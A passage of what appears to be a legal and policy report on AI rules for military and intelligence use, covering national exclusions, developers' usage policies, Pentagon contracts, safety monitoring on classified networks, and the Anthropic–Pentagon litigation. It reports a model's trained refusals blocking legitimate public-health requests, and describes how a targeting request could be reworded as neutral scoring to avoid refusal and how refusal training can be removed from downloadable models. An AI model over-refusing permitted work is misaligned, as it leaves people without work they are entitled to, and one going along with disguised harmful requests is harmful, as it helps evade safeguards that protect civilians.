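If the intelligence agency in the running example worked for a European state, it might not have to carry out the convention's risk and impact assessments. But the state would still have to follow the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that protects privacy and the right to an effective remedy. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception of messages needs independent authorisation at the outset, then supervision and independent review. Those safeguards should cover the agency's use of AI to choose which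 intercepted messages its analysts read.

The defence exclusion has no similar condition, but it doesn't cancel other treaties. The right to life and the law of armed conflict can still limit what the military command does, although states dispute how far human rights treaties apply to strikes abroad. None of these rules requires anyone to test the model for missed details before an officer relies on it.

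### The exclusions in South Korea and Italy

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained above a computing threshold, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions.

The Korean law excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. A commercial model that the army buys doesn't seem to qualify, since the developer didn't build it only for defence, so the developer's duties would continue. A model built and used only for the army could fall outside the law entirely. The exclusion covers "artificial intelligence" in general, which avoids the problem with the EU's exclusion, which mentions systems but not models.

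Italy's Law 132 of 2025 excludes national security work by the intelligence services, defence work by the armed forces, and some cybersecurity and police work. These bodies must still respect the rights and freedoms in the Italian constitution. The law adds no duties for developers beyond those in the EU AI Act, so a developer's remaining obligations come from EU law.

Italy's government can set detailed rules for the excluded activities through the procedure in its 2007 law on the intelligence services. That procedure lets the government decide how much of those rules to publish, so Italians could know that rules for the intelligence services exist without being able to read them.

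### What replaces the excluded rules

Similar exclusions are common elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares laws, guidance and strategies in places that host no developer of the most powerful models, including the EU, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It finds that exclusions for defence or national security recur across the sample. Separate and frequently unpublished rules govern the excluded activities, so an outsider often can't tell whether a country has secret rules for military AI or none.

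For that reason, Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study. Their point about exclusions therefore covers only the laws they read. They did not count how many countries have such exclusions or assess the rules that apply instead.

Their findings on civilian AI suggest that developers would often have few duties even without these exclusions. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. South Korea has a related duty to assess risks, but it doesn't prescribe tests of what a model can do. In most of these countries, an army that buys a commercial model can't assume that local law required the developer to test it.

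The table compares the laws and proposals. For the convention, the first column describes when a state's duties apply.

| Law or proposal | What triggers the duty | Who or what is exempt | What remains with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Risks from lawful federal activity; duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, a risk framework |
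| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds, with a link to New York | Risks from lawful federal activity; government bodies that train models | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developing a frontier model, with duties that grow with the developer's size | Risks from lawful federal activity | Transparency and incident reports; audits for larger developers |
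| Anthropic's draft bill | Developing a frontier model | Unclear for models supplied only to the military | Periodic outside evaluation |
| Council of Europe convention | A state's or company's AI activities that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | National defence; national security, if the state respects human rights law | No direct duties; national law decides |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training above a computing threshold, for the main safety duties | AI developed and used only for defence or national security | Risk management for commercial models, even if an army buys them |
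| Italy's Law 132 | AI activities in Italy | Specified defence, intelligence, cybersecurity and police work | Duties under the EU AI Act |

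## What can a developer's usage policy do?

If the law exempts an army or intelligence agency from AI rules, the developer's usage policy may be the only AI-specific limit on what that customer does with the model. The policy can forbid uses that AI laws don't restrict, such as ranking military targets. But it works only if the developer can detect a breach and respond to it, and on a classified network the developer often can't do either.

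### What the standard policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from developing weapons and from building or running targeting or fire-control software. Customers may not track people without consent, which rules out facial recognition, "battlefield management" and predictive policing. They also may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. The bans apply to uses rather than whole professions, so an army can use Claude for payroll and a police force can use it for legal research.

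OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also ban developing and using weapons, but they allow customers to use the models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement if OpenAI reviews and approves the use. High-stakes actions in these fields need human review.

OpenAI also bans live biometric identification in public places and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their traits or profile. Both bans closely resemble bans in the EU AI Act. OpenAI's versions also apply to American police, and the federal AI rules ban neither practice. However, OpenAI can grant case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" and doesn't specify which, so a police force might still get permission.

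The table applies both policies to the four customers from the earlier example.

| Customer | Anthropic's standard policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital ranking patients | Allowed if a qualified person reviews the ranking and staff tell patients about the AI | Allowed with human review |
| Police force ranking evidence | Probably banned, if the ranking suggests whom to investigate or charge | Needs approval and human review |
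| Intelligence agency ranking intercepted messages | Banned without a special contract | Needs approval and human review |
| Military command ranking targets | Banned without a special contract | Needs approval, with extra scrutiny for targeting |

This is nearly the reverse of the EU AI Act, which will give the hospital the most duties and gives the command none. Anthropic's policy would even address the nurse who works straight down the list without opening the files, because it requires the qualified person's review to be meaningful. But the command is the customer most likely to negotiate different terms.

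### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's policy lets the company sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic itself judges whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

The best public account of such a contract comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes the policy that applied to the department's work in January 2026. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained throughout.

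Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that the surveillance limits had frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, all customers without such a contract.

In the principles that explain its exceptions, OpenAI says it won't support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. But it says appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People can decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, for how long and in what area. This standard is close to the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, so the principles may add little to the rules the Pentagon already follows on autonomous weapons.

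### How the policies have changed since 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use. The company wrote in its changelog only that it had made the policies clearer, but a spokesperson quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI says its AI can now be used in military applications* said that some national security uses were acceptable, though weapons development and communications surveillance were still forbidden. By October 2025 OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence work. The current version, effective 20 November 2026, also requires approval for law enforcement work and incorporates the principles.

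Meta and Google also loosened their rules. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google deleted from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Microsoft tightened one rule in May 2024, barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

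Anthropic's policy has changed less. The June 2024 version of its *Usage Policy* already contained the exception for government contracts. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote its rules on police use because the old exceptions for back-office and analytical tools had confused people, but it kept the substance. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes effective 12 November clarify existing rules, based partly on misuse in weapons development and surveillance that the company had seen over the past year. The new version also adds controls for machines that Claude operates without human approval. A qualified person must be able to stop such a machine at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection.

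OpenAI and Meta have moved from general bans towards permission for particular customers. This lets a developer treat a cyber-defence team differently from a targeting cell, but outsiders can no longer tell from the public policy what a government may do with the model.

### What the Pentagon's suppliers agreed to in 2026

OpenAI says that its February 2026 contract with the department protects three limits despite allowing "all lawful purposes": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

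The contract's wording is narrower than that summary. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the main restriction on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is vague and that the department can change it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published text only partly supports this reply, because it gives the directive's date in the sentence about testing weapons but refers to department policy without a date in the sentence about human control.

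OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, whereas it supplies models only through the cloud. This argument is good when the weapon is a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but weaker when a system at headquarters selects the targets and sends their coordinates to a missile.

On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. Because the ban covers only surveillance done "intentionally", the department could argue that it doesn't apply when analysts monitoring foreigners also collect Americans' messages.

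Google reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in April, allowing classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The reported text says the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

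The two deals differ most in who controls the filters. OpenAI says it controls its own, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits in Google's contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive about the military work. Google defends the arrangement as responsible and, according to PYMNTS, says it provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", on standard industry terms.

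Google can still decline a project before it signs anything. In February it withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks handle secret data and the most highly classified material (Breaking Defense, 2026). The announcement didn't include the contracts' wording, but Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Anthropic refused to drop its last two bans, and the government's response led to the lawsuit.

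### Accepting the terms

Governments often buy a model through another company, which affects who agrees to the usage policy. Anthropic (2024) set out terms for customers who use Claude through Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI. Those terms incorporate the usage policy and require customers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their own users follow it.

The Pentagon used Claude through platform partners, and it was these companies that agreed to Anthropic's policy. An officer who uses the finished targeting system may never see the policy. If the officer breaks it, Anthropic's clearest complaint may be against the partner, which may know no more about the breach than Anthropic does.

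A government can also remove the policy's limits before the work begins, with an "any lawful use" clause or the GSA's clause.

### Detecting a breach

Anthropic doesn't have to rely on promises from its commercial customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy.

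The monitoring is much weaker on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. It records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores or the department's prompts. The court called the policy for the department's work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

If the military command started striking every building that the model ranked above a certain threshold, with no officer checking the list, it would break the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The prompts might well receive high risk scores, but Anthropic would learn of the breach only if somebody told it. The department or its cloud supplier can presumably read the risk scores, so the scores could help an inspector inside the government.

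Asking questions can also hurt a supplier. The Pentagon justified labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk partly by complaining that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a defence software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

A developer's ability to detect violations is sometimes limited on ordinary cloud services too. Under the 2024 Vertex terms, Anthropic received data on how much a customer used Claude but not on what the customer wrote.

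OpenAI should be able to see more, if its contract works as OpenAI says, because it runs its own classifiers and has staff with security clearances working with the department. It criticises other developers for removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information.

The disagreement is partly about what a classifier can detect. If an analyst asks for a list of everywhere a named person has been, a classifier can identify the request as surveillance. It usually can't determine whether the person is American or whether a court has approved the search. The contract's limits depend on facts like these. OpenAI also accepts in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". OpenAI's approach is probably better than having no view of the work,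 especially against crude or repeated misuse, but it can't replace someone who knows the operation.

### Suspending the customer

Anthropic can warn a commercial customer or slow, suspend, or end its access. On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic's role ends when it hands over the model. The court found that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and the model doesn't change on its own.

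Anthropic does keep some control over whether the department gets newer models. It can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it must train a new one to replace it. If Anthropic refused to supply the replacement, the department would be left with an ageing model, which is a bigger disadvantage the faster models improve. But the refusal could take months to have any effect, and the department could switch to another supplier in the meantime.

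OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. Because it runs the service, it should also be able to cut off access. But it would first have to establish a breach, and the contract's limits largely follow existing law. If the department's lawyers considered an operation lawful and OpenAI's didn't, OpenAI might have to stop a service during a war based on its own legal opinion, with much of the evidence classified.

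Google would have a harder time because its contract denies it a veto over lawful operations. It could presumably still object to an unlawful one, but it would face the same problem of proof.

### Why Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft restricted the Israeli Defense Ministry's access to its Azure cloud in September 2025. On 6 August the Guardian had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored millions of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank in Azure. The unit intercepted the calls with its own equipment and used AI to analyse the audio, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

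Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft could do this because the unit's data was on Microsoft's own machines, reportedly in the Netherlands. The investigators could compare the Guardian's account with Microsoft's business records, including how much storage the ministry used, without examining the intercepted calls. Microsoft's standard terms already banned the practice, so the company didn't have to persuade anyone that the practice broke Israeli or international law. Protests by employees and activists also pressured Microsoft to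 enforce its terms.

Journalists with inside sources exposed the surveillance, which Microsoft had not discovered through its own monitoring. The unit kept the data in a closed-off part of Azure. A supplier to a classified American network might get a similar tip, but it would have trouble confirming the tip without logs or access, and a source who leaked the information could go to prison.

Microsoft's decision also came too late to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft had ended its own involvement, but another supplier could take over. Customers would find it harder to avoid a term that every large cloud company enforced.

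Still, Microsoft's contract restricted the unit, which the EU AI Act probably could not have done, even in a Dutch data centre, because of its national security exclusion.

### Refusals that travel with the model

A refusal trained into a model is present in every copy, including copies on networks the developer can't see. But it can also interfere with legitimate work.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court's order doesn't describe those requests, but a health agency's legitimate questions about dangerous germs can look much like a would-be attacker's. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought Anthropic had caused the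 refusals maliciously or negligently, or that it was dissatisfied with the solution.

Military customers would probably meet this problem more often, since much of their ordinary work involves violence. OpenAI (2026) said in a June statement published by Amnesty International that its standards for commercial models are meant to stop those models from facilitating violence. A model that followed those standards strictly would be little use to an artillery officer, so a developer that wants military customers has a strong reason to train a version that refuses less.

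A model can also fail to refuse harmful uses. The command's contractor could ask it to score a list of buildings from one to ten on a set of criteria without mentioning targets, much as the hospital's contractor asks it to score patients. The request might give the model no reason to refuse, because the harm comes from what the officers do with the scores.

The customer also influences which refusals remain. Before approving each new Claude model, the department and its cloud suppliers test it with prompts that imitate real work. If the model refuses too many, the department can ask Anthropic for changes or choose a competitor. A trained refusal is therefore most likely to last if the customer accepts it or can't find an equally good model without it.

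Filters outside the model are easier to remove than safeguards trained into it, so Google's promise to adjust its filters on request is important. OpenAI says it won't give the department models that lack safety training or have their guardrails turned off.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. DW reports that Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, is a startup that makes open-source AI. A military customer may prefer such a model because the customer can run it on its own machines, modify it and keep using it if the supplier objects or goes bankrupt.

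The developer can still attach a licence to the model that bans its use for weapons or surveillance. But the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model, receives no record of what they do with it and can't stop them from training it to stop refusing requests.

Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models shows how little such a restriction can do. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army published work on a military intelligence assistant they had built on a Llama model without Meta's permission. Meta could say they had broken the licence, but it couldn't take the model back.

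## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon decide?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested what a government can do to a developer that won't drop its usage policy. Two courts reached opposite results in 2026. A federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose another supplier if it dislikes a company's terms, but they disagreed about how much further it can go.

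### The two limits Anthropic kept

The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

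Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic didn't think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

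An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't address either concern. A use can be lawful even if the model does it badly, and Anthropic argued that surveillance law was out of date. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from a wish to second-guess military operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

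Michael later described the negotiations differently, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. If so, his objection was reasonable, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

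The Pentagon hadn't previously treated the restrictions as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The deadline and the two designations

Defence Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, a few weeks after his order on "any lawful use" clauses. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms.

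Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can use it to force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits.

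Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its customer service chatbot.

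Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.
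- **41 U.S.C. 4713**, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, lets agency heads exclude risky information technology. It has a similar list of threats, but it refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert".

The department's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But on 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

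Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she framed the issue as whether the government broke the law "when it went further" than changing suppliers, not whether the Pentagon had to keep using Claude. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

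Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin rejected this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern.

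She also found that Anthropic wasn't a supply chain risk under section 3252. She read the statute as covering covert acts such as hacking or sabotage, not an open disagreement about a contract. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models already on military systems, the government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

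The department had also skipped steps that the law required. It didn't discuss less intrusive measures in its notices to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The department's own rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Notice might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that Anthropic could control deployed models.

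The government didn't defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, so her ruling doesn't settle whether a president could order a similar ban for a lawful reason. She also said the department was free to choose its AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

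### The majority and the dissent in the D.C. Circuit

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the judges expressly did not rule on the merits at that stage. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

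On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He gave three reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. Those restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

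The statute covers manipulation of a product that would "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority seems to reason that a supplier's restrictions can deny or disrupt use even if the supplier is open about them and means no harm. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

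Both sides have a textual argument. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", so an American company with no hostile ties can be a risk under section 4713. But those words only determine who can pose a risk, not what counts as manipulation. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. Frazier's objection seems stronger on that point.

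Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found that the speech hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It excluded the company only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

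Katsas held that prompt notice and a later opportunity to contest the exclusion satisfied due process. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion and that she therefore didn't need to decide the First Amendment claim, as Reason reports. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said there was no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remarks suggest she wanted evidence of something closer to sabotage, as Lin did under section 3252.

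In its summary, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says Henderson argued that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different statutes, and neither has to follow the other.

| Issue | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
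|---|---|---|
| Government action | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can open restrictions count as a risk? | No | Yes, at least together with the other evidence |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
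| When Anthropic was entitled to notice | Before the government acted | Promptly afterwards |

The California case also involved much broader measures, including Trump's ban, which covered agencies with no military role. Fear for the safety of weapons systems can't explain why the National Endowment for the Arts, for example, shouldn't use Claude to design a website. The section 4713 exclusion is easier to link to military needs because it covers only the department's own systems and its contractors' work on them.

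The courts also had different records. After Anthropic objected to the section 4713 exclusion, the department reconsidered it and sent the company its decision in June. Anthropic then filed a second petition, which the D.C. Circuit joined to the first. These steps made it easier for the appeals court to find that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

But these differences don't fully explain the two rulings. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute. Lin found that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, while Katsas found no retaliation behind the section 4713 exclusion. They interpreted much of the same evidence differently. Katsas concluded that the disagreement about the overseas operation left the department uncertain whether it could rely on Claude. Lin saw only a single question from an Anthropic executive, which led to no further action.

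The timing supports both accounts. The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, as Katsas pointed out, but it also tolerated the restrictions for years. Hegseth threatened the designation only after the disagreement became public. Amodei announced his final refusal in a public statement, so the department's reaction to the refusal is hard to separate from its reaction to the speech.

Lin's explanation is more convincing for the order to contractors, which had no legal basis and went far beyond military systems. Katsas's is more plausible for the exclusion from the department's own systems, though Michael's email about being close to a deal is hard to reconcile with serious fear of the company. The government also kept working with Anthropic elsewhere. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic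 model, in April.

### The position in December 2026

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force. The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude and bar its contractors from using it in work for the department. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, so civilian agencies can buy its models, and a defence contractor can use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier cases.

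The court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case, and it appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with the California ruling also give the full court reasons to rehear the case.

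The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides asked the court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August ruling. If it has, the Ninth Circuit could undo Lin's decision or create a firmer conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve.

### What other suppliers feared

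Technology companies worried that the government could treat them the same way. In a brief to Lin, trade associations for government contractors reported that customers had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. They said companies had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's tools. For example, a contractor whose engineers had used Claude to write part of a logistics program might not know whether it had to rewrite the code.

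Four associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also filed the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit. After the court ruled, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors faced more uncertainty. These groups have an obvious interest in keeping the government's powers narrow, since their members want to sell to it on their own terms, but their concern is reasonable. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and a supplier can't easily predict which refusals the Pentagon will consider a threat.

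The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking national security shouldn't end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

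### What the rulings mean for a developer's limits

Neither court held that a developer must accept an "any lawful use" clause. A developer can still set limits and argue for them in public, and both courts treated that advocacy as protected speech. The government can reject the limits and buy from someone else. The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 as also allowing the government to treat a supplier's restrictions as evidence of a security risk and bar its contractors from using that supplier for military work.

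Suppose the developer in the running example will supply the military command only on the condition that an officer approves every target. The command can refuse that condition and buy another model. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon might also bar the contractor that built the command's system from using the developer's model in any of its defence work. The developer would then lose customers who had never objected to the condition.

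The ruling could also affect limits built into a model. Katsas counted Claude's trained restrictions as evidence against Anthropic, along with the company's contract terms and the dispute over the overseas operation. If a law such as the EU AI Act led a developer to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Pentagon could cite those refusals when excluding the model. The refusals alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the same reasoning would then apply to nearly every major developer, including the Pentagon's current suppliers.

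Neither court decided whether Claude can safely carry out autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Lin recorded Anthropic's doubts but didn't test them, and her findings on retaliation and notice didn't depend on how reliable Claude is. Katsas described how Claude could identify a target and launch a strike by itself, and he called the technology's potential for misuse obvious. But he was deciding whether Anthropic's restrictions threatened the department's systems, so he didn't rule on whether the department's use of Claude threatened anyone else.

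The D.C. Circuit came closer than Lin to deciding who should manage the risks. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority considered it the defence secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. In context, this means that the secretary decides which products are too risky for the department to buy. The ruling doesn't require him to test a model before soldiers use it, or specify which tests a developer should run before selling one. If the command's system overlooked the line identifying a building as a school, neither ruling would help determine who should have caught the mistake.

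## What is the case for attaching duties to the model?

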